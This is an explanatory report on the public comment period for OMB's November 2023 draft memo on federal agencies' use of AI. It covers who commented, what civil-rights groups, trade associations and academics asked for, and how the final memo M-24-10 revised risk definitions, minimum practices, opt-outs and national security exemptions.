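# The public comment on OMB's draft memo on federal agencies' use of AI, November to December 2023

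## What did OMB propose, and how did it ask for comments?

On 1 November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that sets management policy for US federal agencies, published draft rules for how those agencies may use artificial intelligence (AI). The rules covered the government's own use of AI, such as screening benefit claims for fraud, matching travellers' faces at the border or controlling an electrical grid, and did not regulate private companies' use. OMB took public comments until 5 December 2023 and issued the binding version, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

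The draft would require every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), most to publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and nearly all to apply safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety. Civil-liberties groups, trade associations and academics asked for changes, sometimes in opposite directions. A footnote in the final memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), refers readers to a separate document explaining how OMB dealt with the comments.

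### OMB's authority

OMB helps the President draw up the federal budget and supervises how agencies manage their money, staff and information systems. To supervise agencies, it relies heavily on memos, which are letters of instruction from its director to the heads of departments and agencies. Agencies must follow these memos, which affect companies mainly through the terms of government contracts.

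OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the 16-page response document released with the final memo, attributes OMB's authority to long-standing statutes on federal information management, which let it set binding policy for agencies' information technology. The consequences for an agency that disobeys are less definite. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several methods of oversight and would not commit in advance to a penalty that the relevant statutes and orders do not specify.

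Besides this general power, OMB had three specific mandates for the memo. The oldest is the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directs OMB to send every agency head a memorandum on the use of AI. To help ensure public trust, the Act also required OMB to publish a draft for public comment within 180 days of enactment. The Act became law in December 2020, and OMB missed the deadline by more than two years.

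Congress added the Advancing American AI Act, which the U.S. Code dates to 23 December 2022. Section 7224(a) builds on the earlier law by listing material that the OMB director must consider when writing the guidance, including the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI and the principles of a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government. Another section requires agencies to inventory their AI uses each year.

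OMB's most detailed and most recent mandate was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register (2023) printed it on the day OMB released its draft. Section 10.1 gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance, in consultation with a new council of agency representatives. The guidance was to include a CAIO in each agency within 60 days, governance boards at the large agencies, required minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety, and a set of uses that count as risky by default. The draft follows these requirements closely. This limited what any commenter could achieve, because OMB could adjust the details of the CAIO's job but could hardly drop the job itself. The order also excluded national security systems from the guidance, and OMB later cited that provision when it refused to include them.

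OMB itself proposed the rule that agencies must switch off AI that falls short of the minimum practices; the order did not require this. One commenter doubted that OMB had the statutory power to impose such a rule. OMB replied by citing both Acts, particularly a clause in section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act on issues the director finds relevant to "appropriate use" of government data. Elsewhere in the same document, OMB treats section 7224(d) as an instruction to write procurement guidance, so the clause looks like an indirect basis for a shutdown rule. The general power over information technology is probably the stronger basis. The two Acts also mattered because they outlasted the order. The Federal Register (2025) describes Executive Order 14110 as revoked, but a later OMB memo still cites both Acts.

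### The three parts of the draft

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, addressed the draft to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023) covered new and existing AI that agencies develop, buy or use, or that others use on their behalf. It applied to independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 executive order had left out. It did not cover AI that is part of a national security system, which federal law defines as a government information system with an intelligence, military or similar function. Some duties applied only to the two dozen large departments and agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act (CFO Act) names.

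The first part dealt with governance. Each agency would designate a chief AI officer (CAIO) to coordinate its use of AI, promote innovation and manage risk. An agency could give the role to an existing official, such as its chief data officer, if that person had significant AI expertise. Each CFO Act agency would also convene an AI Governance Board at least once a quarter, chaired by the deputy secretary with the CAIO as vice-chair. The board would have to include officials responsible for technology, budget, procurement, privacy and civil rights, though an agency could adapt an existing committee.

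Outsiders would be able to follow an agency's progress through two kinds of public document. The first was a compliance plan showing how the agency would meet the memo's requirements. An agency that did not use AI and did not expect to could instead publish a statement saying so. The second was the AI use case inventory, a yearly list of AI uses that the agency sends to OMB and releases in a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to produce inventories, but the Defense Department would give OMB summary figures on AI uses outside its national security systems.

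The second part covered innovation and was mostly advice. Its one firm requirement was that each CFO Act agency publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI use. The strategy would have to cover the agency's main current and planned uses of AI, its computing infrastructure, its workforce and its investment priorities. Young also recommended that agencies give AI developers adequate computing power and software tools, share data internally, speed up security approvals and use special hiring powers to recruit AI staff. Agencies should also look for beneficial uses of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, and put safeguards in place.

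The third part, on risk, produced most of the later argument. It depends on a handful of terms:

- **Rights-impacting AI** is AI whose output feeds decisions with serious effects on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to essential services.
- **Safety-impacting AI** is AI that could affect life and health, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.
- **Presumed uses** are listed purposes, such as sentencing decisions or the running of dams, for which AI falls into one of these categories unless the CAIO determines otherwise.
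- **Minimum practices** are the safeguards that an agency must apply to such AI, among them an impact assessment, real-world testing and continuing monitoring.
- An **extension** is extra time from OMB for a particular AI use to meet the minimum practices.
- A **waiver** is a CAIO's written decision to excuse a particular AI application from one or more of them.

An agency that had not applied the minimum practices by 1 August 2024 would have to stop using the AI until it complied, unless it had an extension or a waiver. Intelligence agencies were exempt, though Young encouraged them to follow the practices. The draft also gave advice on buying AI, and separate guidance on contracts was to come later.

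In *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know*, a post for agency technology chiefs, Martorana and Stosz (2023) wrote that, as a rule of thumb, the draft memo's safeguards apply when AI controls or meaningfully influences the outcome of a consequential decision or action. They gave noise-cancelling headphones and auto-correct as examples of everyday AI that would not trigger the safeguards. Clare Martorana was then the Federal Chief Information Officer, and Conrad Stosz directed AI work in the same office.

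| Time limit in the draft | What the agency must do | Which agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the final memo | Designate a CAIO | All covered agencies |
| 60 days after the final memo | Convene an AI Governance Board | CFO Act agencies |
| 180 days after the final memo, then every two years until 2036 | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that it neither uses nor expects to use covered AI | All covered agencies |
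| 365 days after the final memo | Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies |
| 1 August 2024 | Apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI | All covered agencies except intelligence agencies |
| Every year | Send OMB an AI use case inventory and publish a public version | All covered agencies except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies |

Most of the draft's deadlines ran from the date of the final memo, but the deadline for the minimum practices was a fixed date. If OMB used all of its 150 days, as it did, the memo would appear on 28 March 2024 and agencies would have about four months to apply the practices. Oddly, their compliance plans would not be due until late September, about eight weeks after that deadline.

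### The call for comments

Government Technology reported that Vice President Kamala Harris announced the draft's release. A formal notice, OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), followed on 3 November. In it, Martorana asked for written comments by 5 December through Regulations.gov, the federal website for public comments, under docket number OMB-2023-0020. The White House also published illustrated instructions for first-time commenters, OMB's *Guide for Public Comment on Regulations.gov* (2023).

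Martorana asked the public eight questions. She began with governance, asking whether the CAIO role was flexible enough for agencies that differ greatly in size and expertise, and whether agencies should create new AI governance bodies or expand the scope of existing ones. She then asked how OMB could best advance responsible innovation, and how agencies should use generative AI once they had safeguards in place. On risk, she asked which presumed uses OMB should add, remove or revise, and whether the minimum practices were a suitable baseline for every agency. Finally, she asked what materials would help agencies write the requirements into contracts, and what the inventories should disclose.

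Commenters could also raise issues that OMB's eight questions did not mention. The August deadline, the CAIO's power to grant waivers and the exemption for national security systems were all outside the questions, but each drew enough comment for OMB to answer it separately in its response document.

Businesses had reasons to comment even though the rules would bind only agencies. In *OMB Proposes Far-Reaching AI Risk Management Guidance Following AI Executive Order* (2023), the law firm Wiley Rein told clients that OMB meant to align federal contracts with the President's order and that the guidance could become a model outside government.

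In a letter of 14 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), TechNet, BSA and six other trade groups asked OMB to extend the month-long comment period by at least 60 days. They argued that the draft raised many overlapping issues whose combined effects needed study. They also had other federal consultations to answer during the same holiday period. OMB was taking comments until 27 November on changes to FedRAMP, the programme that approves the security of cloud services for government use. The groups expected those changes to affect agencies' adoption of AI. Several proposed procurement rules were also open for comment.

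OMB refused to extend the comment period. In a footnote to the response document, it said that the comments it received were numerous, varied and detailed, and that some came from the organisations that had asked for more time. SIIA and the Chamber did both submit comments. But OMB could know this only after the period had closed, so the footnote does little to explain the original decision. A more practical reason may have been lack of time, although OMB did not say so. Sixty more days would have moved the deadline to 3 February 2024 and cut the time left for reading comments and finishing the memo from 114 days to 54. The trade groups' complaint about overlap still had some merit, since anyone commenting on the AI rules in November had to guess how FedRAMP would change.

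### Who commented

OMB received 208 written submissions. (Plain-text copies of the response document show "2082" because the mark for footnote 2 follows the number.) The public docket holds somewhat fewer because OMB withheld a few containing information such as social security numbers, and some commenters withdrew theirs.

Comments from civil-rights and privacy organisations are the easiest to trace. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) collected several of them on a web page, *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Use of AI in Government*. The ACLU (2023), the Latino civil-rights organisation UnidosUS (2023) and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote separately. Advocates of open government sent a joint letter, EPIC's *Civil Society Letter re White House OMB RFC* (2023). Unions took part through a broader coalition. The American Federation of Teachers,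 the Communications Workers and the Service Employees International Union signed Public Knowledge's *Big Tent Letter on OMB Comments* (2023), alongside Oxfam America and Friends of the Earth. Some advocates kept pressing after the deadline. In January 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology drew on eight organisations' comments, including its own, for its *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024).

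Among business groups, SIIA (2023) answered OMB's questions one by one, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce posted its *AI OMB Guidance Comments C TEC* (2023). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also commented. Academic submissions included one from the Policing Project (2023) at New York University's law school and two from groups of Stanford scholars and former officials, which appear together in Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023). The Beeck Center (2023) at Georgetown University sent ten recommendations on the digital delivery of public services. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the government, also responded.

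Few of these commenters rejected the draft outright. The ACLU praised many of its provisions before asking for stronger ones, and SIIA commended OMB's detailed treatment of the CAIO role. Some of this praise is customary in such letters. These commenters, all organisations that published their own comments, are also a small fraction of the 208, and the rest may have been less favourable.

No comment by a federal agency, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a state or a city appears on the open web, though the docket may hold some. According to Martorana and Stosz, the next version of the policy would go to the interagency council before OMB issued it. Federal agencies could object there in private, so they had less need to comment publicly.

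That private round makes it harder to tell what the public comments achieved. When the final wording differs from the draft, the cause may be a public comment, an agency's objection in the council, or a change of mind within OMB. The cause is clear only where OMB states in its response document that it made a change because of comments. The document covers 27 topics and usually gives reasons for a refusal, so it is the best evidence available, but it is OMB's account of its own decisions.

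OMB also doesn't name the commenters. It attributes views to "one commenter", "some commenters" or "many commenters" without giving counts, so a reader can link a change to a particular organisation only by comparing what each organisation asked for with what OMB did. Sometimes the two match closely. One of the Stanford groups urged OMB to connect the memo to existing federal policy on open-source software. OMB reports that some commenters made this point, and it added a section on sharing code, but the plural means that others asked for the same thing. OMB summarises one comment asking that inspectors general keep control of their own AI, without oversight by the CAIO. The comment seems to come from an inspector general's office, but an outside advocate could have written it.

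## Which uses of AI should face extra rules?

### How the draft sorted AI

The draft required each agency to review every AI use it was running or developing and decide whether the use was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The minimum practices applied only to uses in at least one of these categories.

OMB's draft defined two categories of AI that would face extra rules. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision or action with "a legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on an individual or a community. The effect had to bear on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities in fields such as housing and employment, or on access to critical resources and services. AI was safety-impacting if it could "meaningfully impact" safety. The definition covered harm to people, including harassment and damage to mental health, and harm to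 strategic assets, including intellectual property.

OMB then added two lists, of eleven entries each, of uses presumed to affect safety or rights. The safety list included running dams and electrical grids, moving robots and vehicles, designing hazardous chemicals and controlling access to government buildings. The rights list included predicting who will commit a crime, deciding asylum claims, detecting emotions or deception, screening tenants, hiring and firing, diagnosing patients and deciding who gets government benefits. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome of a listed use. Unlisted AI that met either definition had to follow the practices too, and agencies could draw up further lists of their own.

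A CAIO could rebut the presumption only after a documented risk assessment of the particular system in its context, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. A rebuttal meant that the AI did not meet the definition, unlike a waiver, which applied to AI that did.

### The case that the draft was too broad

SIIA's *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) makes this argument in detail. SIIA complained that OMB was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk", more widely than the European Union did in its AI Act, which was still under negotiation. It also found that the definition and the list used different tests. The definition covered AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision, while the list covered AI that would control or meaningfully influence the outcome. SIIA could not tell whether OMB meant the list's test to extend or limit the definition.

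"Virtually all" is an exaggeration. Martorana and Stosz had already given auto-correct as an example of AI outside the safeguards, and much ordinary office software would be outside them too. Some of SIIA's complaints about particular entries were stronger. The draft listed "surveillance-related risk assessments about individuals" beside law enforcement, and SIIA pointed out that surveillance could include even a food and drug inspection. The immigration entry grouped matching a traveller's face to confirm identity with deciding an asylum claim. SIIA's long passage on classroom software was less relevant, because the draft governed federal agencies' own use of AI and few agencies run schools.

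SIIA wanted OMB to confine safety-impacting AI to systems that could cause death or serious physical injury. It wanted the definition of rights-impacting AI to exclude systems that are "incidental or accessory" to a decision, and to cover only decisions that the law already regulates. In the entry on benefits, SIIA wanted to count decisions to deny access but not decisions to allow it. It warned that without these changes agencies might avoid tools that would help underserved communities.

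The U.S. Chamber (2023) made the same objection, arguing that the definition of "rights-impacting" could capture AI that is not high-risk and that the government could end up suppressing the modernisation of its own technology. Two technology trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, also thought the categories were too broad.

Vendors had an obvious interest in fewer rules, but they were not the only critics. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, and others raised the problem in a joint comment on government benefits. The draft's entry on benefits was broad, covering decisions on access to "government benefits or services", fraud detection and login checks. Read literally, that phrase includes booking a campsite as well as receiving a disability pension. Safeguards could also hurt people waiting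 for a payment if they delayed a tool that would process claims faster.

### The case for keeping it broad, or going further

CDT (2023) thought the list effective and asked OMB not to remove anything from it. CDT worried most that people fail to recognise high-risk uses. It cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists were poor at identifying who an AI system put at risk, what the harms were and what caused them. It also cited NASA's inspector general, who found that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the word. The NASA finding is about whether staff recognise AI at all, not whether they recognise its risks. Both findings support the concrete lists, examples and guidance that CDT requested. They support a broad definition less strongly, because staff still have to interpret it.

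The ACLU (2023) urged OMB to lengthen the list of uses presumed to affect rights, or at least to resist calls to shorten it. It argued that when an agency wrongly decides that a system does not affect rights, the harm falls on the people subject to that system. The presumption requires the agency to show that a listed use is harmless before it can skip the safeguards.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) dealt with cases near the boundary of the two categories. An automated system that sends notices to benefit applicants does not decide anyone's eligibility, but a late or incorrect notice may cause an applicant to miss the chance to supply a document or to appeal. EPIC expected agencies and contractors to argue that such systems fell outside the categories, because only systems within them would have to follow the demanding practices. It proposed a few basic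 practices for every AI use, such as staff training and a rudimentary impact assessment.

EPIC also wanted OMB to prohibit certain uses of AI or presume them non-compliant. These uses included emotion recognition, social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition, which compares a face with a whole database. OMB declined to ban any use, saying it had already told agencies in the memo not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks.

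CDT asked OMB to add entries on the surveillance of public-housing tenants and on AI aimed at union organising. It also wanted clearer coverage of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which investigates both civil and criminal violations and so did not fit clearly under either the law-enforcement or the immigration entry.

The ACLU also worried about systems that look too simple to be AI. Its Idaho affiliate had sued over a formula that cut some people's Medicaid benefits by more than 30 per cent, and found that the formula was in a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet. PATTERN, a Justice Department tool that informs decisions on releasing federal prisoners, produces a score that staff can add up on paper, although its developers used machine learning to build it. The draft's definition of AI excluded systems that follow only human-defined rules, and the ACLU wanted OMB to state that statistical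 tools count as AI.

OMB kept that exclusion in the final memo but adopted, almost word for word, a smaller ACLU suggestion that no system be considered "too simple to qualify as covered AI" because it lacks technical complexity. This probably helps the argument for covering PATTERN. It does little for cases like Idaho's, where state staff had brainstormed the model and the program was the state's own. The ACLU and CDT both wanted the safeguards to apply to AI that states and cities buy with federal money. OMB said the memo did not cover federal grants, though a footnote in the final memo encourages agencies to consider the minimum practices when they set grant criteria.

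### An exhaustive list, or tiers of risk

Some commenters wanted OMB to replace the definitions and presumptions with an exhaustive list of uses, confined to consequential decisions. An agency could then check the list to know for certain whether a use faced extra rules. OMB refused because AI changes quickly, the government's missions are too varied for any list to be complete, and the risk of a use depends heavily on context. These are good reasons, since an exhaustive list would exempt every dangerous use that its writers failed to foresee.

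Other commenters proposed tiers of high, limited and low risk, like those in the EU's AI Act. OMB answered that its method was more streamlined, since it had already identified the uses that meet a presumptive high-risk threshold. That answer does not explain why AI just below the threshold should face none of the minimum practices. SIIA wanted lighter duties for the less risky systems inside the two categories, and EPIC wanted basic duties for the systems outside them. Their aims were opposed, but both objected to an all-or-nothing rule, and tiers would have partly satisfied both.

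Commenters also asked for a regular process to revise the lists of presumed uses. OMB said the statutes already required periodic updates to the memo, but it moved the lists into an appendix, where it could change them more easily.

### What OMB changed

OMB narrowed both definitions in the final memo and lengthened both lists.

| Point | Draft memo | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting: part played by the AI's output | "A basis" for a decision or action | "A principal basis" for a decision or action |
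| Rights-impacting: who is affected | An individual or a community | "A specific individual or entity" |
| Rights-impacting: services | Critical resources or services | Critical government resources or services, including the ability to apply for them |
| Safety-impacting | AI that could "meaningfully impact" safety | AI whose output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could "significantly impact" safety |
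| Test for presumed uses | Controls or would "meaningfully influence" the outcome | Controls or would "significantly influence" the outcome, in real-world conditions |
| Research | Research and development exempt from the minimum practices | Basic and applied research outside the whole memo, unless it is meant to develop a particular AI application within the agency |

The word "principal" probably matters most. Under the draft, an AI score that was one of several factors in a decision could be enough to trigger the extra rules. Under the final memo, it has to be a main factor. This excludes more than SIIA requested, which was to leave out AI that is incidental to a decision. A score that counts for a quarter of a decision is more than incidental, but a CAIO could reasonably say that it is not a principal basis either. After complaints that the definitions covered innocuous uses, OMB said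 its edits clarified their intended scope. For AI that informs a decision without dominating it, this edit looks more like it narrowed the scope.

Removing "community" from the definition affects AI that is directed at places or groups. Forecasting crime stayed on the list, so software used to choose which streets to patrol is still presumed to be rights-impacting. But a CAIO could now argue that a patrol plan doesn't meet the definition because it concerns a neighbourhood and no specific individual or entity. That argument would have failed under the draft's wording. SIIA had complained that the draft used different tests for the definitions and the lists, and the final memo still does. AI can "significantly influence" an outcome, which is enough for the lists, without being a principal basis for it, which the definitions require. A CAIO has the best chance of rebutting the presumption in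 such cases.

The rights list and the safety list each grew from eleven entries to fourteen, partly because OMB rearranged them. Elections got their own entry, and medical uses now appear on both lists. OMB also added new uses to the rights list, including detecting gunshots, forecasting migration and copying a person's voice or likeness without express consent. The safety list gained the detection of dangerous weapons and decisions to summon first responders, but lost responses to insider threats, meaning threats from an organisation's own staff.

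When choosing which uses to add to the list, OMB considered whether federal agencies were likely to use AI that way, whether the use was concrete enough for safeguards to work, and whether the list already covered it. OMB added the entry CDT wanted on monitoring public-housing tenants, but not the one on union organising. It limited the risk assessments entry to law enforcement, as SIIA had asked, but the benefits entry still covers allowing access as well as denying it.

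OMB also added biometric identification in response to concern about facial recognition. Its response document quotes the new entry as a single item covering suspects, known criminals, missing persons, victims and one-to-many identification in public spaces. The memo published the same day instead has separate entries for biometric identification by law enforcement and one-to-many identification, so OMB may have written the explanation from an earlier version.

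OMB's draft exempted all research and development from the minimum practices, including work to devise new applications, until the agency used the AI in its operations. The final memo removed the exemption for research meant to produce the agency's own AI tools, although an agency may still run controlled tests before it has completed the minimum practices. Research that still qualifies is now exempt from the entire memo.

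### An illustration: one tool, two jobs

Suppose an agency buys a tool that summarises text. One office uses it on news articles, and another uses it on veterans' applications for benefits. OMB mentions these two uses in its response document to show that testing depends on context. The details and the classifications below are illustrative, not OMB's rulings.

| Use of the tool | Draft memo | M-24-10 |
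|---|---|---|
| Summarising news for a press office | Not covered: no decision about anyone's rights rests on it | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Summarising an application for an examiner who reads only the summary | Covered: the summary is a basis for the decision | Covered: the summary is a principal basis |
| Summarising an application for an examiner who also reads the whole file | Probably covered: the summary is still a basis and may meaningfully influence the result | Doubtful: the file is the principal basis, though the summary may still significantly influence the result |

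In the last case, the benefits entry in the final memo may still create a presumption that the tool is rights-impacting, if the summary steers the examiner towards some facts and away from others. The CAIO could then try to rebut the presumption by showing that examiners rely on the full file. Whether the tool is rights-impacting therefore depends on how the staff work as well as on the software. An examiner with a heavy caseload may stop opening the files, and the tool would then become rights-impacting even though the software hadn't changed.

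### National security

The Brennan Center's *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance* called for an end to the draft's wholesale exemptions for national security systems and intelligence agencies. The ACLU argued that these exemptions covered some of the government's gravest decisions, such as whom to surveil, place on a watchlist or target with lethal weapons.

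OMB noted in the draft that other policies governed these systems. The ACLU replied that those policies were mostly general principles with no binding rules, and that a Defense Department toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary. The ACLU wanted the safeguards to apply wherever possible, with adjustments only where national security strictly required them.

EPIC focused on dual-use systems, which serve both national security and ordinary purposes. The statutory definition of a national security system includes information systems whose use "involves intelligence activities". EPIC's example was the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which officials use to decide on visas and passports and which links to a facial recognition system. EPIC cited a 2016 count of more than 290 million passport-related records and 184 million visa records in the database. Intelligence agencies also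 have access to it, and EPIC feared that this could exempt the whole database from the memo.

EPIC proposed exempting national security uses of AI from the safeguards, rather than whole systems. For example, the State Department would have to apply the safeguards when it used facial recognition to handle a visa application, but the National Security Agency would not have to when it searched the same database. Agencies would also have to justify each exemption to OMB. The ACLU similarly wanted every agency to identify which systems it considered national security systems and explain why, so that agencies could not use the label to exempt ordinary policing or immigration work.

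OMB kept the exemptions for national security systems and intelligence agencies, saying that its legal authorities did not allow it to change them. It cited Executive Order 14110, which excluded national security systems and left them to a separate National Security Memorandum that had not yet been issued. The Advancing American AI Act did not cover the intelligence agencies. OMB added that federal law limits which systems can count as national security systems and that agencies do not apply the label lightly.

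The order settles the matter for national security systems, but the reply is weaker on intelligence agencies' other AI. As the ACLU had pointed out, the order did not exclude those agencies as a group, and the Act did not expressly exempt them from the minimum practices. OMB could also have relied on the AI in Government Act and its general power over information technology, and it applied other parts of the memo to intelligence agencies, including the duty to appoint a CAIO. Exempting them from the minimum practices therefore seems to have been at least partly OMB's choice. The practical difference may be small, since most of intelligence agencies' use of AI probably involves intelligence activities and so falls under the other exemption.

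OMB summarised the dual-use problem in its response document but did not answer it directly. The final memo excludes AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". The word "when" gives some support to EPIC's approach, under which the same AI could be exempt for one use and covered for another. But if the consular database as a whole is a national security system, AI built into it is a component of that system however officials use it. OMB left agencies to decide such cases themselves and did not require the written justification that EPIC and the ACLU had requested.

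## What should agencies have to do before using such AI?

### The practices in the draft

OMB's draft set eight minimum practices for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. An agency had to complete the first three before using the AI, or by 1 August 2024 if it was already using it. It had to continue the other five for as long as it used the AI.

1. Write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks and the quality of its data.
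2. Test the AI in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Have an office that did not help develop the AI review the assessment and the test results.
4. Monitor the AI for declining performance and new effects on rights or safety, with a human review at least once a year.
5. Reduce any new risks, or stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable.
6. Train the staff who operate the AI, partly to combat automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary evidence.
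7. Keep the AI from intervening directly in high-risk decisions without human consideration.
8. Describe the AI in plain language in the public use case inventory.

Rights-impacting AI carried six more, the first two of them before use:

1. Test the AI for discrimination and use representative data.
2. Consult the groups it affects.
3. Keep monitoring it for discrimination.
4. Notify people when AI meaningfully influences a decision about them.
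5. Give them a way to contest the result before a human.
6. Let them opt out of the AI in favour of a human, where practicable.

Commenters who disagreed about much else supported real-world testing. Stanford RegLab (2023), in the comment on government benefits that Ho and Pahlka signed, called it one of the draft's most important elements. Laboratory benchmarks are poor at showing whether a model built on one hospital's patients will perform far worse at another, or whether staff will over-rely on a tool or ignore it.

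The ACLU (2023) cited a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool estimated how likely officials were to take a child into care over the next two years, not how likely the child was to suffer abuse. Some call screeners told researchers that children often entered foster care without any concern about abuse. The ACLU concluded that testers should consult a tool's eventual users and that evaluations should be truly independent. However, both the draft and the final memo allow the evaluator to be the CAIO, whose job includes promoting AI.

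OMB barely changed the practices on independent evaluation and staff training. It reworded several others, mostly making them stricter:

| Practice | Draft memo | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing | Show, "to the extent practicable", that the AI will bring its benefits and that the agency can limit its risks | Show the same, without that qualification |
| Monitoring | One practice covering technical monitoring and a yearly human review | Two practices: technical monitoring, and a broader yearly review of whether the AI's risks, benefits and setting have changed |
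| New risks | Stop using the AI if the risk is unacceptable and mitigation "is not practicable" | Stop using it if the risk is unacceptable and mitigation strategies "do not sufficiently reduce risk" |
| Human oversight | No direct intervention by AI in high-risk decisions without human consideration | The agency identifies decisions that AI may not take without extra oversight, and adds a fail-safe where a human cannot step in at once |
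| Public notice | An inventory entry, with a link to it where people encounter the AI, if practicable | An inventory entry, and timely notice to people who use the service and are likely to feel its effects |

### Comparing AI with other options

Under the draft, an agency that could not measure the expected benefit in numbers should show that AI was "a good fit" for the task. CDT (2023) wanted every impact assessment to compare the AI with alternatives that do not use it. The comparison would show whether the agency could meet its goal better without AI, and would give affected groups a baseline for judging the AI. CDT expected the change to be simple, because a federal questionnaire on algorithms already included a question about what other approaches an agency had considered. EPIC also warned against adopting AI for its own sake and asked OMB to remove or revise passages that promoted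 adoption.

OMB understated the change when it replied that the draft already told agencies to decide on evidence whether AI suited a task, and that the final text kept this language. The final memo asks agencies to show that AI is "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies", which is close to what CDT requested. But that sentence still applies only where an agency cannot quantify the benefit, so an agency with good figures on waiting times could argue that it need not make the comparison.

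### Opting out

CDT and EPIC welcomed the right to opt out. Stanford RegLab objected that the draft covered so many government services that the right might extend to software used deep within an agency's internal processes. Its "extreme example" was the Postal Service, which began adopting automatic character recognition in 1965 and cannot let people opt out of digit recognition when they post a letter. Reading mail by hand on request could threaten the finances of the whole system.

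The draft would probably not have required this, since it called for an opt-out only "where practicable". Stanford RegLab was more concerned about how cautious officials would read the rule. It recalled that modern GPS satellites carried outdated software because someone had mistaken an offhand example in policy guidance for a requirement. It also gave examples from disability appeals at the Social Security Administration, where AI could digitise documents, search files, check draft decisions for errors or set the order in which judges take cases. Opting out of the first three uses would create work for staff and do little for the claimant. Setting the order of cases could do more harm, because a claimant placed at the back of the queue waits longer for money.

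OMB kept the opt-out and added exceptions. Agencies don't have to offer an opt-out if they use the AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. A CAIO can also waive the requirement by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, or that an opt-out would impose "undue hardship on the agency". OMB also softened the draft's statement that an opt-out "must exist" where people reasonably expect an alternative or would suffer unwarranted harm without one. The final memo calls an opt-out "especially critical" in those cases.

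None of the new exceptions mentions postal readers or document scanners. For these tools, an agency would have to rely on the words "where practicable", the hardship waiver, or the narrower definition of rights-impacting AI, which Stanford RegLab had also asked for. The fraud exception matters more to the public, because someone whom software wrongly flags for fraud has good reason to want to deal with a human. That person keeps the rights to notice and to human reconsideration, though those rights are also qualified.

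### Notice and appeals

The draft required notice when AI "meaningfully influences the outcome of decisions specifically concerning" a person. Stanford RegLab thought agencies could read this as a duty to give a separate notice and explanation for each piece of software. In its view, a judge who decides benefit appeals must give reasons but should not have to explain a legal database's search algorithm. The ACLU wanted stronger notice provisions. OMB reported that other commenters wanted agencies to notify people before using AI on them, and replied that a uniform rule would be impractical for such varied decisions. However, a footnote in the final memo asks agencies, wherever feasible, to notify users before AI takes an action that significantly affects them.

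The final memo requires an agency to notify a person when use of the AI "results in an adverse decision or action" about them. The memo's examples are a denial of benefits and a finding that a transaction is fraudulent. An agency therefore does not have to notify someone whose claim AI helped approve. An agency might also argue that a denial resulted from the examiner's judgment, even if an AI summary influenced that judgment. But OMB deleted "where practicable" from this rule, so an agency can no longer skip a notice just because sending it is difficult.

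The draft strongly encouraged agencies to explain decisions that AI had influenced, but the final memo only tells them to meet any existing duties to explain them. Stanford RegLab had argued that the science of explaining individual AI outputs was too weak to support a general requirement.

Stanford RegLab asked OMB not to create a second appeals process alongside the existing one. It accepted that existing appeals might need to change, for example so that reviewers do not defer to the AI's first answer. It also cited research showing that individual appeals are poor at correcting systemic errors, and suggested comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set made without AI. OMB agreed that agencies could "leverage and expand" existing appeals, and added "where practicable" to the draft's duty to offer human reconsideration. An agency that cannot offer an appeal must set up some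 other form of human oversight.

Some commenters feared that by waiving the notice rule, a CAIO could excuse an agency from giving notice that the Constitution requires. OMB answered that the minimum practices add to existing law and do not replace it.

### Training data and trade secrets

The draft told agencies to document the origin and quality of the data behind their AI, though agencies usually buy AI from companies that keep their data and models private. According to OMB, a number of commenters said nobody could exhaustively document training sets of hundreds of gigabytes, and that trying to might expose vendors' trade secrets. They wanted the rules to focus on an AI system's outputs rather than the data used to build it. They suggested that agencies collect summaries showing that a system was robust and fit for its purpose, or document only the data they added themselves, for example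 when adapting a vendor's model.

Other commenters wanted agencies to ask for more. Stanford RegLab suggested that vendors might need to provide source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or training data so that agencies could assess their systems. EPIC wanted agencies to show that the data was good enough for the AI's purpose, and also necessary and proportionate to it. Some commenters wanted records of developers' licences for training material.

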